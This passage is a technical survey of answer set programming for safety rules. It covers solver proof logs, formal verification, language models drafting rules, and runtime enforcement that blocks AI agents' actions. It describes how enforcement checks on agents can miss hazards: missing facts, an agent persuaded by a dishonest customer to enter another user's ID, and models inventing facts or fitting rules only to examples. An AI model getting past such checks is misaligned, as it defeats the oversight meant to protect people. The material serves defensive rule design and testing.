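This doesn't help when rules defeat themselves through a cycle, as in the ring of three doors where each is shut unless the next one is. For such cases the writer can give each rule a switch and ask the solver to turn off as few rules as possible:

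```
shut(1) :- not shut(2), not off(1).
shut(2) :- not shut(3), not off(2).
shut(3) :- not shut(1), not off(3).
{off(1..3)}.
:~ off(X). [1, X]
```

The solver finds three optimal answer sets, each with a different rule turned off. Turning off the first rule, for example, leaves only door 3 shut. Removing any one rule therefore repairs the program, but a person has to decide which rule is wrong.

An unsatisfiable core is less useful in answer set programming than in classical logic, where a contradictory set of sentences stays contradictory when we add more. The constraint `:- not forbidden(d1).` has no answer set by itself, but it gets one when we add the fact `forbidden(d1).` A part of a program that has no answer set alone may therefore cause no problem in the full program, so a debugging tool has to examine the rules together.

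### Checking the solver's answer

Anyone can check an answer set by building the reduct, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to check. The software relies on that answer to test for a skeptical permission: it adds `:- -forbidden(d1).` and treats "unsatisfiable" as confirmation. If a solver bug produces that answer wrongly, the software could open the door without permission.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found such a bug in clasp:

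```
{b; c} :- 1 {not e, b}.
:- not b.
```

The first rule allows the solver to include `b` and `c` if at least one of `not e` and `b` holds. Nothing derives `e`, so the program has two answer sets, one with `b` alone and one with both. clasp 3.4 reported no answer sets. Because gringo adds an auxiliary statement that avoids the bug, it affects only programs written directly in clasp's input format or produced by other tools. The maintainers fixed it within three days of Philipp's report on 18 November 2026, after the release of clingo 5.8.3.

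A proof log protects against such bugs. The solver writes down its reasoning, and a much simpler program checks each step. For the fire door during an evacuation, with *allowed* standing for `-forbidden(d1)`, the relevant clauses are

1. evacuation
2. ¬smoke
3. ¬evacuation ∨ smoke ∨ allowed
4. ¬allowed

Clause 1 is a fact, and clause 2 comes from the program's completion, since no fact or rule yields *smoke*. Clause 3 is the evacuation permission, and clause 4 is the constraint added for the test. The proof is one line, "contradiction, from 1, 2, 3 and 4". The checker doesn't have to search, because it follows the clauses in that order. There is an evacuation and no smoke, so clause 3 requires *allowed*, which clause 4 rules out.

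Proofs about answer set programs also need steps that add loop formulas, for cases such as the two officers who have authority only from each other. *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (2019) introduced ASP-DRUPE, a proof format with such steps, and showed that a checker can verify a proof in time polynomial in the proof's length.

Philipp had AI coding agents extend clingo 5.8.3 to write proofs in its default configuration. The agents also wrote two checkers, and formal verification tools proved that each accepts a proof only if the solver's answer is correct. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. In 15,693 runs across 100 combinations of settings, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. Another 322 runs used options for which the extended solver does not write proofs. Writing proofs increased solving time by about 16%.

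Philipp then planted defects to test the safeguards. The checkers rejected every false proof in this test, but the surrounding tools missed several other defects. One changed the function that prints the verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof. Philipp fixed these gaps, but a safety case should still treat the code that passes a verdict to the robot as a possible point of failure.

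The proofs also begin only after grounding, so if gringo left out the smoke rule for door 57, the checkers would accept correct proofs about the wrong program. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* that clingo provides no certificate for grounding. They built a grounder for first-order logic that logs every transformation and a separate program that checks the log. Checking takes only a small constant factor longer than grounding alone, but the system doesn't cover answer set programs.

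SMT solvers have a wider choice of proof formats and checkers. cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, and one tool replays them in the proof assistant Lean. Philipp extended Z3 to write proofs and certified all 3,726 of its answers in the verification of 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. Proofs are needed there too, because Philipp found that Z3 could wrongly report "unsatisfiable" for some formulas about finite sets.

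Another SMT solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so the contradiction it proved depended on assumptions that no longer applied. A similar proof about a fire door might assume that yesterday's evacuation is still under way. The checker must therefore read the original rules and facts itself instead of accepting the solver's version of them.

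### Proving that the rules meet a specification

A proof log covers one answer for one set of facts, but the tool anthem can prove that a program is correct for every set of facts the user allows. *Anthem 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which is available as a command-line program (Docs.rs, *anthem 2.0.0*).

For the fire door, the writer supplies the program with `ab1` and `ab2`, using `allowed` instead of strong negation, which anthem does not accept. The specification is a first-order sentence:

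```
spec: forall D (forbidden(D) <->
  door(D) and (not evacuation or smoke(D))).
```

A "user guide" states which predicates are inputs and which are outputs:

```
input: door/1. input: evacuation/0. input: smoke/1.
output: forbidden/1.
```

anthem forms the program's completion and passes the question to Vampire, an automated theorem prover for first-order logic. A successful proof shows that the program and the sentence agree on *forbidden* for any number of doors, without grounding. The same method can show that a rewritten program gives the same verdicts as the old one, even if the two use different abnormality predicates.

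A failed proof attempt does not settle whether two programs are equivalent, because Vampire may have missed a proof. Fandinno and colleagues describe two programs that express the frame problem, the difficulty behind the Yale shooting example, which anthem did not prove equivalent within five minutes. After a person supplied one intermediate claim for it to prove by induction, anthem proved them equivalent for any number of time steps in under eight seconds.

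anthem also has limits on the programs it accepts. It does not handle rules that count or sum things, and for this task it refuses programs that are not tight, such as the rules about officers who delegate authority in a circle. The user can override the second restriction after proving by hand that the program meets a weaker condition called local tightness. *SM-based Semantics for Answer Set Programs Containing Conditional Literals and Arithmetic* (2025) extends the underlying theory to more of clingo's language.

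SMT solvers can prove similar properties of rules written in classical logic, and AWS uses one to analyse Cedar policies. When a property fails, they can return a counterexample, such as an evacuation with smoke in which the rules still permit opening the door. For an answer set program, the writer can look for counterexamples by running clingo on a model of a small building, with choice rules to generate the inputs, and then try to prove the general claim with anthem.

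A safety case that cites a proof from anthem still relies on Vampire and on anthem's translation of the program. *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)* (2026) addresses the reliance on Vampire by checking its proofs in Lean.

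## Drafting rules with language models and enforcing them on AI agents

Solvers and proof checkers can only process formal rules, which few building managers can write. A language model can draft one from an ordinary sentence such as "fire doors stay shut except in an evacuation". Other software then has to enforce the rule on an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Researchers have tested both drafting and enforcement, mostly on puzzles, program code and simulated robots.

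### Drafting with a solver in the loop

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, gave language models problems in English and had them write answer set programs in a loop:

1. The model writes a program.
2. clingo runs it and returns the answer sets or an error message.
3. The model reads the output and either accepts the program or rewrites it.
4. The loop ends when the model accepts, or after a fixed number of revisions.

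The instructions were the same for every kind of problem and contained no solved examples. The five models, all now more than a year old, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.

Two of the benchmarks involve defaults. MultiLogicNMR has rules with exceptions and conflicts, and asks whether a conclusion follows skeptically or credulously. BoardgameQA gives contradictory rules and states which of them take precedence. Ishay and Lee also ran the loop with an SMT solver, so that the models had to write the rules in classical logic. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models:

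| Method | MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | MultiLogicNMR, credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.0% | 52.9% | 84.7% |
| Model with an answer set solver | 92.9% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Model with an SMT solver | 35.8% | 35.0% | 60.1% |

Guessing would give 33.3% on MultiLogicNMR.

Having the models write programs did not improve overall accuracy on BoardgameQA. Adding a short guide to answer set programming left the average almost unchanged, at 82.4%. DeepSeek V3 lowered that average by falling from 71.3% alone to 44.0% with the solver and the guide, while the other four models rose from an average of 88.0% to 92.0%. Ishay and Lee suggest that BoardgameQA is easier for an unaided model because the text states which rules take precedence, so the model can apply that order step by step. The models may also have seen the benchmark in training, since it dates from 2023.

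The fire-door rules with a stated precedence resemble BoardgameQA. The unranked escort and quarantine rules are closer to MultiLogicNMR because answering a question about them requires tracking two answer sets. A solver is therefore likely to help most when a rule book still has unresolved conflicts.

### Why the classical versions scored near chance

With the SMT solver, the models answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the skeptical questions. Ishay and Lee attribute this to classical logic's lack of default negation. For the same reason, classical logic gave no conclusion about the fire door when the robot's only fact was *door*.

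However, if the program is tight, completion can compile such defaults into classical logic, and an SMT solver can then answer both skeptical and credulous questions. The low scores therefore show only that these models did not compile the defaults unprompted. An SMT solver may still be able to handle the rules once they are compiled. With the SMT solver, o4-mini reached 80.0% on BoardgameQA, while the other models scored between 49.5% and 64.0%. A fairer test would tell the models to complete their rules, or have a separate program do it.

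The SMT solver often did better on puzzles without defaults, reaching 72.2% on the largest logic-grid puzzles, against 56.2% for answer set programs. Ishay and Lee think this is because models have seen much more code for SMT solvers in training. For a safety rule with exceptions, the practical choice is to have the model draft an answer set program, then use ordinary software to produce the classical version if anyone needs it.

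### Errors that revision leaves behind

Revision raised average accuracy across all the benchmarks from 54.6% to 78.0%, but it mainly repaired syntax. On the logic-grid and Sudoku puzzles, the number of programs that did not compile fell from 360 to 18, while the number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127. clingo can report a misplaced bracket, but it cannot detect that the author wanted the door to stay shut during a drill.

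The models also accepted wrong programs. Of the programs Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% gave wrong answers, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3. A model judges a program's output by comparing it with the English text, so a model that has misread the text may misjudge the output in the same way. Even at 5%, one or two rules in a rule book of 30 separately drafted rules would be wrong.

Stronger models probably make fewer mistakes. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that could run and repair its programs any number of times within a time limit. It solved all 128 problems in every run, including a DNA assembly problem that took an average of 26 program executions. Szeider contrasts this with an earlier test in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. By late 2026, Philipp's coding agents were extending clingo.

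These results do not show whether a model can draft safety rules. In ASP-Bench, the label "default" marks problems with soft constraints or preferences, which a program would express with penalties rather than exceptions. The benchmark also checks the solution to only one instance of each problem, but a safety rule has to be right for every set of facts. A fire-door program with no rule for smoke would pass if the only test case was an evacuation in clear air.

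Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe some misreadings in detail. They had OpenAI's o1 write rules for household robots, coding agents and self-driving cars:

| Intended rule | Rule that o1 wrote |
|---|---|
| Do not pour liquids where this is unsafe | Never pour, so the robot cannot water a plant |
| Do not delete critical configuration files | Protect only the files named in the examples |
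| Drive slowly in fog or rain | Limit the speed only in the fast lane |

The pouring rule turned a default into a strict rule, while the other two left out cases that the author meant to cover. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report that the drafted rules had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so nearly everything the rules blocked was dangerous, but about three in ten dangerous tasks got through. They recommend giving the model more precise requirements. The guideline behind the pouring ban, "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", includes no exceptions.

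### Learning exceptions from people's decisions

People who supervise an agent approve some of its actions and reject others, and these decisions can reveal exceptions that nobody wrote down. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use such decisions to revise an agent's safety rules. Their rules combine predicates, each of which tests one property of an action, and an exception is a negated predicate:

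destructive command ∧ ¬temporary file → block

The system starts with an expert's rules and a set of traces, which are logs of agent sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the rules on the traces and collect the mistakes, both safe traces that the rules flag and unsafe ones that they miss.
2. Give the mistakes to ILASP, a program that learns answer set rules from examples. ILASP looks for the smallest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe traces from the wrongly flagged safe ones.
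3. Turn the result into possible edits, such as adding a condition, an exception or a whole new rule, or dropping a condition.
4. Test each edit on all the traces and keep the best one. Stop if none improves the score.

In one example, the first rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that fetch software packages, so the system adds the exception "unless it is a package manager". The revised rule still misses a script that steals credentials by reaching the network through another route. To catch it, the system adds a second rule, which flags sessions that read credentials and contact an outside host.

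The exception for package managers now also covers someone installing a malicious package, unless the package steals credentials. If no trace contains such an installation, nothing in the data counts against the exception. The fire door has the same problem. Suppose a robot with only the general prohibition keeps a log. In every evacuation so far, the air was clear and people overruled the robot to open the door. The rule "forbidden unless there is an evacuation" then fits the log perfectly, but it has no condition for smoke. If the log contains no drills, "forbidden unless the bell is ringing" fits equally well, although the bell also rings during drills.

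ILASP can only use predicates that someone has supplied, and Ma and colleagues provided between 16 and 24 for each domain. Without a predicate for gas, the system can't learn an exception about gas. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) use a language model to extract the vocabulary from stories before ILASP learns rules about, for example, what a character is carrying. A robot would still need a sensor for any new predicate.

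Ma and colleagues measured the rules by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. For agents that run code, the score rose from 0.698 with the expert's rules to 0.980 with the revised rules, and false alarms fell from 31 to 2. For household robots, the score rose from 0.493 to 0.933. The expert's rules for the robots missed 35 unsafe traces, while the revised rules missed 3 and added 4 false alarms.

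Both scores are probably too high. The robot score appears to count all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, including those the system learned from. For the coding agents, the language model that generated the safe traces was told to avoid triggering the security predicates, which makes those traces easier to tell apart from the unsafe ones. Ma and colleagues also tested rules learned from 70% of the tasks on the remaining 30%. The rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, and the robot rules missed about one unsafe trace in nine.

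The F1 score is also a questionable target for a safety rule, because an edit that removes two false alarms but misses one more hazard can raise it. A cautious rule writer could have the system reject any edit that permits an unsafe trace the old rules blocked.

The learned rules are at least readable. Ten practitioners compared them with explanations from a language model that classified the same traces. They preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated them equal in the other 19. A fire officer who reads "forbidden unless there is an evacuation" can ask whether smoke should also be an exception, even if the log never mentions smoke.

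### Stopping an agent before it acts

AgentSpec, the language of Wang and colleagues, checks an agent's planned action before the agent carries it out. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they all hold. The fire-door rules could be

```
rule @fire_door
trigger open
check is_fire_door
      !evacuation
enforce stop
end

rule @smoke
trigger open
check is_fire_door
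      smoke
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides stopping the agent, a rule can ask a person, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider. No rule grants permission, and an action goes ahead if no rule intervenes. Adding the drill therefore takes one new rule and no changes to the old ones, but a fire officer's order would need a new condition in the first rule.

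Each predicate is a function that returns true or false, so whether `!evacuation` behaves like default negation depends on what the programmer makes the function return when the alarm panel sends no signal. Wang and colleagues wrote their own rule about pouring cautiously. The robot must stop unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, so it also stops for unfamiliar objects. This single rule covered 96 dangerous scenarios.

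Hand-written rules stopped the household robot from carrying out any of the dangerous tasks in the ten hazard categories, whereas without them it had carried out up to 79% of the tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also intercepted more than 90% of the risky code and prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios, and checking the conditions took a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the coding agents from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so these results are weak evidence of how well rules work against hazards that a rule writer has not foreseen.

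Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that software could enforce 93 of 126 detailed requirements (74%) in this way. The requirements were for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant; a language model wrote those for the medical records assistant. The researchers also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% stated no requirements for the agent and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

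All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a customer owns a ticket before the agent cancels it. Most of these rules would gain little from a nonmonotonic language, which is more useful when exceptions interact. But some simple "unless" rules are hard to enforce in any language. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires someone to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check for that word, but the exception then doesn't cover a customer who writes "I want my money back".

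Hong and colleagues also compared agents that had the rules only in their instructions with agents whose tools enforced them:

| Benchmark | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
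| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, users seeking violations | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

Enforcement prevented all these violations because the tools rejected every call that broke one of the rules. The improvement in completed tasks was statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for the airline. Hong and colleagues think the improvement came from the error messages, which explained why a call was rejected, so the agent could look for an allowed way to finish the task.

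This may be why enforcement helped their agents, while the household robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks. AgentSpec's `stop` ends the task without giving the agent another chance. A robot at a fire door should also get the reason for a refusal. If it learns there is smoke behind the door, it can lead people to another exit instead of standing still.

### The same policy in rules, code and a language model

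Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compared an answer set program with hand-written Python code and with a language model (gpt-oss-120b) that was given the policy in its instructions. All three received the same facts. The first task was to decide which of 16 tools an agent could install. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious variants that kept the original descriptions, such as a document converter that secretly sent the documents elsewhere.

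The facts came in four tiers, each adding a new kind of evidence to the previous ones. In the table, "6 / 0" means that the system rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the eight harmless ones:

| Evidence | Answer set program | Hand-written code | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Also system calls | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Also effects seen in trial runs | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
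| Also analysis of the source code | 7 / 2 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 2 |

At the third tier, the answer set program, the hand-written code and the language model did equally well. At the fourth, the answer set program rejected two harmless tools and the code rejected five, but the program also admitted, with restrictions, a malicious tool that the code rejected. The language model did as well as the answer set program, so the difference probably comes from the strict risk thresholds in the code rather than from an advantage of answer set programming.

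More evidence also caused new mistakes. The answer set program rejected a harmless tool that lets an agent control a terminal, because the source code showed that the tool could run programs and capture the screen. These abilities are dangerous together, but an administrator may need both, and the policy lacked a suitable exception for such tools.

Ravindran and Deochake then tested decisions about individual actions in 20 scenarios. In one, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on an outside website. The task permits each action separately, but together they could leak the records, so the policy blocks the combination. All three systems decided all 20 correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they treat the result as evidence that the programs match the specification, not as a measure of performance in real use.

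They also removed parts of the policy while keeping the facts the same. Without its explicit rules, the language model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right. It blocked four it should have allowed and allowed one it should have blocked. Without the rules about combinations of actions, the hand-written code got 16 right and wrongly allowed four. A further simplification reduced the number right to 12.

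They did not weaken the answer set program in the same way. The experiments therefore show that a system needs explicit rules about combinations, but not which language expresses them best. The case for the answer set program is instead that it always gives the same answer to the same facts and that a reviewer can read the rules behind a decision. The language model also used about 3,300 tokens for each decision about an action.

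### Missing and invented facts

The perfect scores came from complete facts. In a running system some facts will be missing, and the rules in ToolGuardian then behave differently depending on where `not` occurs. In simplified form, three of them are

```
admit(T) :- tool(T), not deny(T).
block(I) :- uses(I,C), controlled(C), not authorised(I,C).
risk(W)  :- before(W,I,J), sensitiveRead(I),
            externalUpdate(J), not exempt(W).
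```

The second rule is safe when an authorisation is missing, because it blocks any action that uses a controlled ability without one. A missing exemption in the third rule is equally safe. But the first rule admits a tool when there is no evidence against it. If the trial run failed to record that the tool sends data elsewhere, the program may fail to derive `deny` and so admit the tool. The writer can fix this by adding the condition `tested(T)`, so that a lack of evidence against a tool counts in its favour only after a completed test.

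A missing fact can also let an unsafe action through when the condition has no `not`. If the log omits the database read, `sensitiveRead` fails and the agent may send the records to the outside website. The second rule doesn't check an ability that nobody has listed as controlled.

An agent can also supply false information about whom it is acting for. In the airline test, the tool for cancelling tickets compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent provides. This check catches an agent that has confused two customers, but it would not catch one that a dishonest customer had persuaded to enter the owner's ID. The ID should therefore come from the login system.

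In *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues use answer set constraints to check facts that a language model extracts from a user's request. If a shopper asks for cashmere coats "for a business meeting" and the model adds a filter for suits, a constraint rejects the filter because suits were not in the request. Their system also leaves the final click on "apply" or "submit" to the user. They have not yet evaluated it on real websites, and this kind of check finds facts the model invented but not facts it left out. Smoke reports for a fire door should therefore go from the detector to the rules without passing through the agent's language model.

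### Testing a drafted rule

A drafted rule needs tests with verdicts that a person has chosen in advance. A practical set has one case in which no exception applies, one for each exception, one for each pair of exceptions and one for each fact that could be missing.

Take the answer set program with `ab1` and `ab2`, including the lines for drills and for a fire officer's order. Four circumstances matter: an evacuation, an order, smoke and a drill. With *door* alone the verdict is "forbidden". The next table gives the program's verdicts for each circumstance alone and for each pair:

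| | Alone | With an order | With smoke | With a drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Order | allowed | | forbidden | allowed |
| Smoke | forbidden | | | forbidden |
| Drill | forbidden | | | |

If the robot receives an order during a drill, the program lets it open the door, because the line about drills cancels only the evacuation permission. Now that the test has exposed this case, the building's managers must decide whether they want this behavior or regard orders given during a drill as part of the exercise.

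For the missing facts, the tester takes a case whose verdict depends on a report, removes the report and asks what the verdict should be now:

| Lost report | Facts that remain | Program's verdict | Is this acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | door | forbidden | Only if people have another way out |
| Order | door | forbidden | Yes, if the officer can repeat the order |
| Smoke, during an evacuation | door, evacuation | allowed | No, the robot may open the door onto a fire |
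| Drill, while the evacuation alarm sounds | door, evacuation | allowed | Yes, because the evacuation may be real |

The program fails the smoke test. Its writer must require a report of clear air or add another safeguard, such as calling an operator before the robot opens the door.

With n exceptions, this procedure needs 1 + 2n + n(n−1)/2 cases. That is 15 cases for the fire door and 496 for a rule with 30 exceptions, which can combine in more than a billion ways. Some faults appear only when three or more circumstances coincide. For a small rule, clingo can run every combination and list those with no answer set, several answer sets or no verdict. Nobody has to choose verdicts in advance for this search, but it can't detect when a single clear verdict is wrong.

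Whoever drafts a rule should not also choose the verdicts its tests expect. If a language model writes both the program and the tests, one misreading can affect both. The drafting model should not see the test cases either, because it may fit the program to them, as o1 did when it protected only the files in its examples. Ravindran and Deochake also recommend using independently written scenarios for future policies and testing whether the scenarios exercise every rule.

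They also recommend mutation tests, in which the tester deliberately damages the program and checks that at least one case then fails. Deleting the line about drills makes the robot open the door in an evacuation drill, so the test for that pair catches the damage. But if the tester deletes

```
forbidden(D) :- door(D), smoke(D).
```

all 15 cases give the same verdicts as before, because the general prohibition still keeps the door shut when there is smoke. If the tester adds maintenance, which switches off that prohibition, to the list of exceptions, the case with both maintenance and smoke reveals the missing line. The damaged program gives no verdict there, and a robot that may do anything not forbidden would open the door onto the smoke.
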